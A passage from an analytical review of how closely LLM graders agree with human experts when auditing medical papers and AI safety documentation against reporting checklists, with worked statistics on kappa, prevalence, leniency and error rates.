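Even this minimum is too low to be a fair test of the published figure. It assumes an LLM that answers "compliant" every time, which would be right on only 69.7% of items. To reach 80.6%, at least 10.9% of all verdicts must be correct answers other than "compliant", which raises the minimum kappa to 0.46.

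The published kappa of 0.280 therefore can't come from the same pooled table as the 80.6%. It could be an average of separate kappas for each item or trial, which are often much lower than a pooled kappa. Macro F1, the mean of three F1 scores that each measure agreement on one verdict, has a similar problem. The paper lists a macro F1 of 0.634 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the F1 scores it publishes for the three verdicts allow at most 0.617.

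The pooled kappa is thus at least 0.46 for the "fair" result on CONSORT and about 0.46 for the "almost perfect" result on STROBE. The difference between 0.826 and 0.280 therefore comes mostly from how the two papers calculated their coefficients. The similar pooled values don't show that the graders were equally good, because the two studies used different documents and checklists, and the STROBE figure includes pairs of humans.

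The F1 scores for single verdicts are more informative. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.887 on "compliant", but a grader that always answered "compliant" would score 0.821. On "non-compliant", GPT-5 mini scored highest of any model, at 0.385, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. A grader that assigned "non-compliant" at random, at the same rate as the reference, would score about 0.15.

Some of this weakness may come from the output format. The prompt asked each LLM to list the non-compliant items and the items that didn't apply, and to leave out compliant ones. The scoring therefore counted any item the LLM skipped as one it had checked and passed. An LLM that returned two empty lists would have been 69.7% accurate. The study can't distinguish careless reading from leniency, though a prompt that required a verdict on every item might have made that possible.

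Other errors came from misunderstanding. The LLMs often accepted a description of how researchers generated the random sequence (item 8a) as evidence that they had concealed it from the staff enrolling patients (item 9). Those are separate safeguards, and 62% of the trials did not report concealment.

### What the human reference accepts as satisfied

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) also used CONSORT in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*. On 50 trials that humans had already annotated, GPT-4 reached 84% accuracy and a "macro F1" of 0.89, far above the 0.634 on RCTBench.

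These are different statistics with the same name. GPT-4's precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.85 give an F1 score of 2 × 0.93 × 0.85 / (0.93 + 0.85) = 0.89 for the "met" verdict alone. The comparable score on RCTBench is 0.887, for "compliant", so the two studies agree almost exactly on this measure.

Studies have reached different results on how well LLMs detect omissions. The accuracy, precision and recall that Srinivasan and colleagues report imply that about 75% of items were met and that GPT-4 caught roughly 81% of those that weren't. Its F1 score on omissions was therefore about 0.72, nearly twice the best score on RCTBench, although GPT-4 is older than most of the models tested there.

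The prompt is one likely reason. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the LLM the whole article again for each criterion and asked it to reason step by step before each decision. The model therefore had to check for each omission separately and could not give a verdict by default.

Another likely reason is that the reference labels define compliance differently. Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, explain that existing collections of annotated trials usually record whether an article contains *any* text related to an item. For example, SPIRIT, the checklist for trial protocols, has an item on care after the trial that covers both follow-up care and compensation for harm. In those collections, a protocol that mentions only one of them would count as satisfying the item. In RCTBench, incomplete reporting counts as non-compliant, so a grader must also notice when part of a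 topic is missing, which is harder than noticing that all of it is.

Chen, Li and colleagues obtained the most favourable result in this literature on the easier version of the task. Their system, *AutoReporter* (2025), gives OpenAI's o3-mini the full text and no examples. Against expert annotations of 200 trial protocols and reports, its accuracy was 90.1% for CONSORT and 92.1% for SPIRIT, with a kappa above 0.70 for both. A kappa of 0.70 at 90.1% accuracy requires chance agreement of no more than 67%, so the documents must have omitted many items, and the accuracy can't be explained by nearly all items being satisfied. On a second dataset, built from the expert ratings in ten systematic reviews, mean accuracy was 91.8% and kappa was above 0.6.

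Jiang and colleagues tested a harder version of the task on the same 200 documents, splitting the checklist items into 119 questions about specific details, such as whether a paper gives the precision of its estimated effect. In February 2026 tests, a specialised model first picked out the relevant sentences, and GPT-5 used those to answer the questions. The mean AC1 between GPT-5 and the experts was 0.796, slightly higher than the 0.782 between two experts.

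That comparison overstates GPT-5's performance because the two figures come from different sets of articles. On six articles that both experts had annotated, the experts agreed with each other at an AC1 of 0.841, while GPT-5 agreed with their agreed answers at 0.684. When GPT-5 received the same human-selected sentences the experts had used, its AC1 rose to 0.763, so imperfect retrieval accounted for about half the gap.

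The answers were also very lopsided. For example, the answer to whether the document included the consent form as an appendix was "no" for 198 of the 200 documents. GPT-5 did beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer to each question. Comparing it with that baseline is a better check than AC1 alone.

Performance fell sharply when Jiang and colleagues skipped the retrieval step and gave the LLM the full text. Its F1 score was 0.476 on ten questions about five pairs of documents. That sample is tiny, but the contrast with *AutoReporter*, which also used the full text, suggests that a high score for detecting a topic isn't evidence that an LLM can judge whether the reporting is complete. In one typical error, the LLM accepted a confidence interval for a different quantity as the precision of the effect.

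### Overlooked and invented omissions

*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) reported the sensitivity and specificity of LLM graders on PRISMA, the checklist for systematic reviews. A grader with low sensitivity marks satisfied items as missing, and one with low specificity marks missing items as satisfied. The reference grades came from two earlier audits in which pairs of humans had graded every item.

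The largest test used Qwen3-Max on 120 reviews from rehabilitation journals. Sensitivity was 95.1% and accuracy was 78.2%, but specificity was 49.3%, meaning the model marked about half of all omitted items as satisfied. These figures imply that about 63% of items were satisfied and that kappa was about 0.49.

The counts for individual items add up to about 1,170 overlooked omissions and 180 invented ones. On 13 items, Qwen3-Max answered "yes" for all 120 reviews, so it missed all 318 omissions that humans had found on those items, and its kappa on each item is zero. In 92 of those cases, the review didn't explain how its results were tabulated or displayed. But on the two items about certainty of evidence, the model made only seven errors in 240 verdicts, and its kappas were 0.93 and 0.95.

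The invented omissions were just as concentrated, with 138 of them on three items: protocol amendments, availability of data and the search strategy. A human could remove a large share of Qwen3-Max's errors by rechecking its "no" answers on those three items and grading the 13 always-yes items from scratch, but the pooled kappa doesn't show which items need this review.

Other models had the opposite tendency. On ten reviews from emergency medicine, GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7%, so it caught most omissions but also rejected nearly a quarter of the satisfied items. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 33.9%, so it accepted nearly all the satisfied items but missed about two-thirds of the omissions. The table shows these results alongside those for CONSORT. For the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, the prevalence and the share of omissions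 caught are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall, and all the kappas are calculated from rounded figures.

| LLM grader | Checklist and study | Prevalence | Satisfied items passed | Omissions caught | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | PRISMA, Kataoka and colleagues | 58% | 97% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | PRISMA, Kataoka and colleagues | 63% | 95% | 49% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | PRISMA, Kataoka and colleagues | 58% | 77% | 86% | 0.6 |
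| GPT-4 | CONSORT, Srinivasan and colleagues | 75% | 85% | 81% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | CONSORT, Srinivasan and colleagues | 75% | 75% | 86% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CONSORT, Srinivasan and colleagues | 75% | 77% | 93% | 0.6 |

LLM graders differ in whether they more often miss real omissions or report false ones. Qwen3-Max missed more than six omissions for each one it falsely reported, while GPT-4o-mini falsely reported nearly ten for each one it missed.

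GPT-4o was lenient in two studies and strict in a third, so leniency isn't a fixed property of a model. It was lenient when Kataoka and colleagues asked for the whole PRISMA checklist at once, and when RCTBench also asked for its whole checklist at once. It was strict when Srinivasan and colleagues asked about one item at a time. This difference in prompts may explain the results, but the checklists also differed, and the versions of GPT-4o may have differed too. No study has varied only this part of the prompt, so the explanation remains a guess.

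The choice between a lenient grader and a strict one also depends on the documents. On the emergency medicine reviews, GPT-5 is more accurate than GPT-4o (about 81% against 71%) and has a higher kappa. Suppose each model kept its error rates from those reviews on the running example, where 70 of 1,000 items are omissions.

| LLM grader | Omissions caught, of 70 | Omissions invented, of 930 | Observed agreement | Kappa |
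|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 25 | 93% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 212 | 78% | 0.27 |

GPT-4o now scores better on both statistics, although neither grader has changed and GPT-5 still catches two and a half times as many omissions. With so many satisfied items, GPT-5's false objections outweigh the extra omissions it catches. An auditor with time to check 272 objections would still prefer GPT-5, but one who publishes the verdicts unchecked probably wouldn't. These counts are only an illustration, because real error rates may change when the documents improve.

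### Events that may not have happened

Four CONSORT items concern events that may not occur in a trial: changes to the methods (3b), changes to the outcomes (6b), interim analyses (7b) and stopping the trial (14b). When a paper doesn't mention any change to its methods, a grader could reasonably answer either "not reported" or "not applicable".

The two main CONSORT studies count opposite answers as wrong when an article doesn't mention an event that may never have happened. On RCTBench, the LLMs' most frequent systematic error was answering "not applicable". They would explain that the article mentioned no important changes, but the reference answer was "non-compliant" because authors should state that nothing changed. Srinivasan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini marked such items as unreported, and their reviewers counted that as an error because the events hadn't happened.

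A grader that followed one study's rule perfectly would fail the other's test. The four items make up 11% of a 37-item checklist, so they can shift an agreement rate by several percentage points even if the LLM reads equally well. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped all four before their main analysis and concede that this probably inflates the model's overall performance.

Graders also disagreed on this kind of item in other studies. In the PRISMA study, humans credited 58 of the 120 reviews with reporting amendments to their protocol, but Qwen3-Max credited only eight of those 58. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026), three LLMs scored the same 20 immunology trials. The models differed most on item 14b, where their average scores were 0.70 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

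### Scores for whole documents

Many audits publish a compliance score for each document instead of individual verdicts, and the choice of LLM can change those scores substantially. In the study by Tsybulnik and colleagues, the average score across the 20 trials was 80.8% with ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five trials met a 90% threshold when ChatGPT-4o graded them, but none did with either of the other models. Weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 between pairs of models. The study had no human reference, so it can't show which model was right. All the scores are lower than they would be in most audits because the researchers counted "not applicable" as zero.

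*Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines* (Forero, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max on 20 systematic reviews of acupuncture. Human experts gave the reviews an average PRISMA score of 61.2%, while the LLMs gave them between 84.3% and 90.6%.

The LLMs agreed with the experts on 60.5 to 70.4% of items. Because partly reported items earned half a point, the experts marked at most 61.2% of items as fully reported, so a grader that always answered yes would have agreed with them at most 61.2% of the time. GPT-4o (61.8%) and Qwen 2.5 Max (60.5%) did about as well as that maximum. In an earlier study, Woelfle and colleagues (2024) found similar accuracy, 63 to 70%, for LLMs on the previous version of PRISMA, although Jiang and colleagues note that combining humans with AI raised accuracy in that study to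 between 89 and 96%.

Forero and colleagues repeated their test with PRIOR, a checklist for articles that summarise several systematic reviews. GPT-4o's average score was 63.2%, not significantly different from the experts' 57.1%, and the researchers concluded that it performed similarly to human experts. But GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the four models on individual items, at 67.9%. DeepSeek had the highest, at 74.0%, although its average score of 71.0% was furthest from the experts'. GPT-4o's average was closer than DeepSeek's because its errors in scoring items too high and too low came closer to cancelling out.

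#### A 14-point gap with a kappa of 0.70

*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out a clinical study and writes it up. In a small validation, Claude Sonnet and a human graded three of the system's reports on 28 items from TRIPOD+AI, the checklist for studies of prediction models. The system had used the same checklist while writing, so most items should be satisfied. Claude Sonnet marked 96% of the items as present, and the human marked 82%. The paper describes their agreement as substantial, with a kappa of 0.70.

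A kappa of 0.70 is impossible if both percentages cover the same 84 verdicts. The two graders would have disagreed on at least 14% of items. Even if the human agreed with every one of Claude's objections, observed agreement would be 0.86, chance agreement 0.79, and kappa about 0.32. The paper doesn't give the paired counts, so it is unclear where 0.70 came from.

The percentages are worrying even without a coefficient. The human found about 15 omissions and Claude raised only three or four objections, so Claude caught at most about a quarter of what the human found. Kim and colleagues explain that Claude accepted code that was "available upon request" where the human wanted a public repository, readily accepted that a study was novel, and often failed to notice missing or inaccurate references to figures.

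Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of the three models that Tsybulnik and colleagues compared. Evidently, a model can be stricter than other LLMs and still be less strict than a person, at least on a different checklist.

### Newer models and other human references

In the few direct comparisons, newer models haven't been clearly more accurate than older ones. Kataoka and colleagues added GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to a second test on ten rehabilitation reviews. GPT-5.1 was 80.2% accurate and Gemini 3 Pro was 81.3% accurate, compared with 83.0% for the older and much cheaper Grok-4 Fast, and the confidence intervals overlap. With only ten reviews, the test could have missed a modest improvement. The newest models in any of these studies are ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The repeat runs with Gemini 3.1 measured its agreement with its predecessor, not with humans.

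Some disagreement will remain however good the models become, because humans disagree too. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) compared models from early 2024 with two sets of human verdicts on the same 41 trials, one from a published audit and one from the researchers' own grading. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the audit on 86.5% of items and with the researchers on 81.6%. Those accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old, but the two sets of human verdicts also differed, with a kappa of 0.65.

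How researchers collect the human verdicts also matters. Srinivasan and colleagues had reviewers check GPT-4o-mini's decisions on 70 further articles and reported 91.7% agreement. That figure combines the decisions reviewers called correct (81.2%) with those they called partially correct (10.4%). Because the reviewers were judging the LLM's answers instead of grading the articles independently, a persuasive rationale could also have led them to accept a verdict they wouldn't have reached alone.

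## How AI safety documentation has been graded

Auditors have begun to use checklists to score the safety documents that AI developers publish, much as they score medical papers. Few studies show how well human and LLM graders agree on these documents, because several used only humans and others used only LLMs. Prevalence, the share of checklist items that a document satisfies, is also much lower than for medical papers and is often well below half.

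### The documents and what graders look for

A *model report*, also called a system card or model card, accompanies a model's release and describes how the developer tested it. The tests may cover whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A *safety framework* is a standing policy in which a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems must also assess whether their systems comply with the AI Act, relying largely on technical documentation that few outsiders see.

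In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present STREAM, a checklist for model reports that they developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Like STROBE, it concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. Some of its 28 criteria are simple, such as whether the report states the number of test items. Others cover information that developers rarely write down, such as which results would have shown the report's conclusions to be wrong.

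Each criterion has a list of "minimum" elements and a list of "full credit" elements. A report partially satisfies the criterion if it contains every minimum element, and satisfies it if it also contains all or most of the full-credit ones. Graders can disagree about what counts as "most". They can also disagree about sensitive information, because a developer may withhold a detail for security reasons if an independent third party has seen it and vouches for it. A grader who searched only for the detail would wrongly record an omission.

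Two of the criteria concern grader agreement, because many benchmarks have free-text answers that need grading. If humans graded them, the report should state how closely the graders agreed. If a model did, the report should state whether this "autograder" was compared with human graders or other autograders. As worded in the summary checklist, the autograder criterion is weaker, because a report can meet it without giving the results of the comparison, and the comparison can be with another autograder, which may make the same mistakes.

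### How often human scorers agree

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the three analysts independently recorded a verdict and a short rationale on each criterion. All three analysts then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time.

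The graders acknowledge that some subjective judgement was unavoidable and that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their verdicts, but they give no agreement figure, so readers can't tell whether the two analysts differed on 5% of criteria or 30%. The analysts recorded their verdicts before the meetings, so the rate could still be calculated. It would probably overstate how consistently other graders would apply the rubric, because all three people involved in the grading also helped to write STREAM and share an understanding of it that an outside auditor, or an LLM that has only the text of the standard, lacks.

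Some criteria are alternatives to one another, such as those for human and automated grading, so Reed and colleagues count 23 in total. Eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were at best partially satisfied. No report met the remaining seven, which include giving an example test question and describing in full how the testers drew out the model's best performance. Coverage of any single benchmark was less complete. The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another, and the Gemini report satisfied at most 5 of 19 on any benchmark.

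The best figures for human agreement come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers score every indicator independently and then discuss their disagreements. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports 85.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67 for ten companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) report percent agreement, from which kappa can be estimated by assuming that the scorers awarded points at about the same rate as in the final scores.

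| Edition | Pairs of verdicts | Observed agreement | Average final score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% | 37 | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% | 58 | about 0.70 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% | 41 | about 0.78 |

The estimates barely depend on that assumption. For 2024, any assumed rate between 40% and 60% gives a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. The prevalence paradox has little effect on scores this balanced.

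Pooling is more of a problem. In the final scores for 2023, 18 of the 100 indicators were satisfied by no company and another 11 by exactly one. Even if about half the companies satisfied each of the other 71, shuffling the verdicts within each indicator would make 37% of pairs disagree, compared with 47% for shuffling across the whole list. Scorers who knew only how often companies satisfy each indicator would therefore have had a pooled kappa of at least about 0.20, and the actual scorers' within-item kappa was at most about 0.6.

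Differences between companies can raise a pooled kappa in the same way. In 2025, three companies averaged 78 points, seven averaged 36 and three averaged 15. Two scorers who knew only which of these groups a company was in, and awarded points at random at that group's rate, would have a kappa of 0.20. An LLM grader that recognises a company's name could therefore achieve some agreement with human graders from the company's reputation for openness.

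When the 2023 scorers disagreed, it was usually because one had overlooked some information or they had read an indicator's detailed criteria differently. The researchers then sent the scores to the companies. Eight of the ten contested some scores, 8.75 on average, and their totals rose by an average of 1.25 points, or about ten of the some 640 points that the scorers had refused. Medical audits rarely get a check like this, but it corrects errors in only one direction, because companies have good reason to point out disclosures that the scorers missed but no reason to return points they didn't deserve.

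For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues also used AI agents to search for information on companies' practices. The agents found useful material, but the team still reviewed each piece by hand, and two people did the scoring as before. Agreement was higher that year, but the team had also rewritten many of the indicators and changed the set of companies, so the increase has no single obvious cause.

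### LLM graders checked only against other LLMs

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a fully automated system that searches the web for a model's documentation and passes the results to three LLMs, which vote on whether each topic is "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. At that price anyone could repeat the audit weekly, which would be impossible for the human team behind the Transparency Index, whose latest edition took a year.

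Mamirov and colleagues didn't compare any of these verdicts with a human's, and they don't report how often the three LLMs agreed. They write that they validated the system on several kinds of model, both open and closed. This shows that the system runs on varied documentation, but not whether its verdicts are right.

Some of its results look surprising beside the human scores. The system puts xAI among the most transparent providers, with about 80% compliance, while Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score in their index. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while the Index focuses heavily on training data, computing power and how people use the model, so a company could deserve a high score on one and a low score on the other. But lenient LLM graders would produce the same pattern, and without human verdicts on even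 a small sample, there is no way to tell how much of the gap is due to leniency.

The search step can cause errors in the opposite direction. If the search misses a page that contains the required information, all three LLMs will probably vote "absent" even though the developer published it. Comparing their votes won't expose the mistake because they all receive the same search results, whereas two people who search separately might catch it.

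*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports agreement between LLMs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol independently coded 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, and Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements. These reports cover how developers built their models more than how safe the models are, but several of the coded items also appear on transparency checklists.

| Disclosure | Reports that make it, of 40 | Agreement between the two LLMs | Kappa |
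|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training tokens | 29 | 93% | 0.81 |
| Computing power used | 12 | 95% | 0.88 |
| Evaluation by a third party | 8 | 93% | 0.75 |
| More than one training run | 4 | 95% | 0.78 |
| Training data mixture, in enough detail to rebuild it | 2 | 75% | 0.30 |

The LLMs agreed equally often on computing power and on the number of training runs, but kappa is lower for training runs because so few reports mention more than one. The low kappa for the data mixture has a different cause, since the LLMs also agreed less often on that item. They could answer "full", "partial" or "none", and 31 of the 40 final verdicts were "partial". A grader that always answered "partial" would have matched the final verdicts on 78% of reports, slightly more often than the LLMs matched each other. Türkoğlu rightly calls the count of two full disclosures the least certain number in the paper.

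Both LLMs had to support every value with a verbatim quotation, and if a script couldn't find the quotation in the report, the value dropped to the lowest level. This guards well against invented disclosures but can't catch overlooked ones, because when a grader misses a disclosure, the script has no quotation to check. Türkoğlu notes that no human has yet checked the coding.

#### Agreement of 93% with an alpha of 0.43

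In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how often developers' own accounts of revisions to their safety frameworks identify the commitments that changed. Zhu traced commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 rows for whether a change was material, whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, and whether the developer announced it. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then adjudicated 244 rows individually and spot-checked the rest.

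To test the coding, Zhu had the same model repeat it three times and re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat disagreed with the existing verdict. New instances of the model then coded those rows without seeing Zhu's verdicts. The table compares their verdicts with Zhu's using Krippendorff's alpha, which is nearly the same as kappa on data like these.

| Question | Observed agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
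| Was the change material? | 93% | 0.43 |
| Did it strengthen or weaken the commitment? | 83% | 0.78 |
| Did the developer announce it? | 75% | 0.61 |

The question with the highest agreement has the lowest alpha, which Zhu attributes to 93% of these rows being material. The agreement rate and alpha together imply that both coders called about eight changes immaterial, and that only one of them did for about 17 others. They therefore agreed on roughly a third of the changes that at least one of them called immaterial. The low alpha reflects a real difficulty in recognising immaterial changes, at least in the rows Zhu selected because they were disputed. Over all 710 rows, of which about two thirds were material, the three repeat runs agreed at alphas of 0.92 to 0.94, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 97%. In the disputed rows, raw agreement is four points lower and alpha is half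 as high.

The study's main result depends most on the question about announcements. Zhu found that 64% of material changes were silent by a strict standard, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and 30% by a lenient one, which doesn't. A partial announcement might, for example, name a class of commitments without saying what happened to them. Graders disagreed mainly about whether an announcement was full or partial, so the 64% depends much more on who does the grading than the 30% does. STREAM's "partially satisfied" is also a middle verdict and may well cause similar disagreement.

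Two more models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of 50 rows. On the 33 rows that involved the full three-way choice about announcements, their alphas with Zhu's verdicts were 0.59 and 0.60. Their alpha with each other on the announcement question was 0.79. The models seem to share a threshold that differs from Zhu's, but the data don't show which threshold is better.

Zhu eventually changed 125 of the announcement verdicts, and agreement with the three repeat runs then rose from about 0.70 to about 0.85. Some of that rise was bound to happen, because Zhu had chosen which verdicts to reconsider based on where they disagreed with the repeat runs. Zhu acknowledges that these steps test consistency with the codebook, and says the study's most consequential limitation is that no other human coded the rows.

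### LLM graders checked against experts

Real compliance documentation is mostly confidential, so *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic documents. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or supervising exams. For each excerpt, the model first drafted instructions on whether and how the system should breach one article of the EU AI Act. Three members of a team of six legal experts then scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

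The experts' alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one expert who scored well below the others and one who scored well above them. Leaving these two out raises alpha to 0.786. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

Ten LLMs scored the same excerpts. Marino and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the median expert using a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 close behind at 0.849.

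Most of these values are higher than the experts' 0.651, but that doesn't show that the LLMs agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other. The LLMs were compared with the median of three experts' scores, which removes much of each expert's harshness or generosity, so almost any competent grader will agree with it better than with an individual expert. A fairer test would also compare each expert with the median of the others.

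The low kappa for o3 mini comes mainly from leniency. It scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7% lower. Yet its rank correlation with the experts was 0.798, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.779, even though Claude Sonnet 4 had a much higher kappa of 0.772. So o3 mini put the excerpts in roughly the right order but scored them too high. An auditor could partly correct for that by requiring a higher score before accepting a document. Asking for harsher judgments is less effective. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but did worse on the other three measures.

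The way the excerpts were made also raises these kappas. The generating model wrote a third of them to comply and the rest to contain breaches, and the experts used the whole scale, with a variance of about 2.2. At that spread, Gemini's kappa corresponds to a mean squared difference from the experts of about 0.6. If an auditor graded real documents whose scores had a variance of only 0.5, errors of the same size would give a kappa of about 0.4. Real documents may also be harder to grade. The experts found the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but a breach that a model was told to write may be easier to spot than something a company left out.

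#### One to two points from the experts

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, used real documents, but these were public policy documents rather than developers' reports. Five LLMs compared pairs of them on 15 aspects of AI safety, such as data quality or red-teaming, and scored their similarity from 0 to 5. Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs. The LLMs' scores differed from the researchers' by between one and two points on average.

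The LLMs differed from the researchers by an average of one to two points on a scale from 0 to 5, while any two researchers differed by an average of 0.78 points, based on the individual scores listed in the paper. A grader that gave every aspect a 2 without reading anything would have differed from the researchers by 1.11 points, which is near the better end of the LLMs' range. An LLM could therefore get a difference in this range without being able to tell similar documents from different ones.

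Semitsu and colleagues suspect that the LLMs did badly because the prompt contained no detailed rubric or examples. All five were open-weight models, and stronger models might do better. The researchers saw LLM-written summaries and comparisons of the documents before scoring the documents themselves, which may have brought their scores closer to the LLMs', so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

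### Items that developers nearly always disclose or nearly always omit

Some items on AI checklists have a prevalence close to the running example's 93%. Mamirov and colleagues analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% mentioned interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

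How easy an item is to satisfy also depends on how much detail it requires. Nearly all the Hugging Face cards included something about computing requirements, but on the 2023 Transparency Index, companies earned only 17% of the points for computing power. None stated the amount used in training precisely enough to get the point for it. Companies did best on indicators about the user interface, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, where they earned 85% of the points. Indicators about the effects of the model's use were among the hardest, and companies earned 11% of those points.

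Several safety items are often missing or thinly documented. In 2025, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model, although a large overlap can make test scores meaningless. In the Atlas, deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety are each worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. For missing or thin information, the models lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

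So most items are satisfied when they cover basic facts, particularly when a brief mention is enough, but this isn't true for much of what a safety auditor wants to know. Swapping the two verdicts throughout turns a checklist with 93% of items satisfied into one with 7% and leaves kappa unchanged. The always-yes grader becomes an always-no grader, which matches the human on 93% of items by treating developers as if they disclose nothing.

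Percent agreement hides different kinds of error on items that most documents disclose and items that few disclose. The table assumes a checklist with equal numbers of basic facts, which 93% of documents disclose, and safety details, which 7% disclose. The lenient grader has roughly the error rates of Qwen3-Max on the PRISMA checklist, and the strict grader has the reverse.

| Grader | Basic facts | Safety details | Both pooled |
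|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: passes 95% of disclosed items, catches 50% of omissions | 92% (kappa 0.42) | 53% (kappa 0.11) | 72.5% (kappa 0.45) |
| Strict: passes 50% of disclosed items, catches 95% of omissions | 53% (kappa 0.11) | 92% (kappa 0.42) | 72.5% (kappa 0.45) |
| Always "yes" on basic facts, always "no" on safety details | 93% (kappa 0) | 93% (kappa 0) | 93% (kappa 0.86) |

The lenient grader agrees with humans on 92% of verdicts about basic facts, even though it misses half the omissions. Its leniency is more obvious on safety details, where developers omit much more and it still credits them with half of what they left out. An LLM that agreed with humans on 92% of verdicts in a medical audit could therefore drop to 53% on the harder parts of STREAM while reading just as carefully. The strict grader has low agreement on basic facts but high agreement on safety details, even though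 it misses half of the few safety details that developers disclose.

The last grader has by far the highest pooled kappa, for the same reason as the two graders who never read the documents. An LLM could easily have learned from published audits which items developers usually disclose, and STREAM, the Index and the Atlas all mix items that are usually disclosed with items that usually aren't.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven STREAM criteria. None of them contains an adequate example question or falsification condition, so an LLM could match every human verdict on these criteria even if it could not recognise one.

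Findings about what *no* developer discloses are also fragile, because a single mistaken "yes" overturns them. In 2023, the Index had 18 indicators that no company satisfied. If an LLM grader wrongly gave credit for 10% of missing disclosures, independently for each of the ten companies, it would still agree with the humans on 90% of the verdicts for those indicators. But its chance of crediting no company on a given indicator would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it would identify only about six of the 18 as indicators that no company satisfied.

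## From agreement to error rates and corrected scores

A grader that wrongly credits 10% of missing disclosures has a specificity of 90%. An auditor who knows this figure and the grader's sensitivity can work out how many omissions the grader will miss, how many it will falsely report and how far it will distort a compliance score, for any set of documents on which the two rates hold. Agreement coefficients don't allow this because they combine the two rates with the share of satisfied items in the validation sample.

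### The two error rates and Youden's J

In the 1,000-verdict table, the LLM grader's sensitivity is 900/930 = 0.968 and its specificity is 20/70 = 0.286. Two common summaries combine these rates:

Balanced accuracy = (0.968 + 0.286) / 2 = 0.63

Youden's J = 0.968 + 0.286 − 1 = 0.25

An always-yes grader has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its J is 0. Any grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the documents has the same balanced accuracy and J. J takes its name from a 1950 paper by W. J. Youden, but Peirce had used it in 1884 to score Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes (0.549) and raised false alarms on 72 of the 2,752 other occasions (0.026), so Peirce's score for him was the difference, 0.523.

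J is closely related to kappa. With v as the prevalence,

κ = J × 2v(1 − v) / (1 − p_e)

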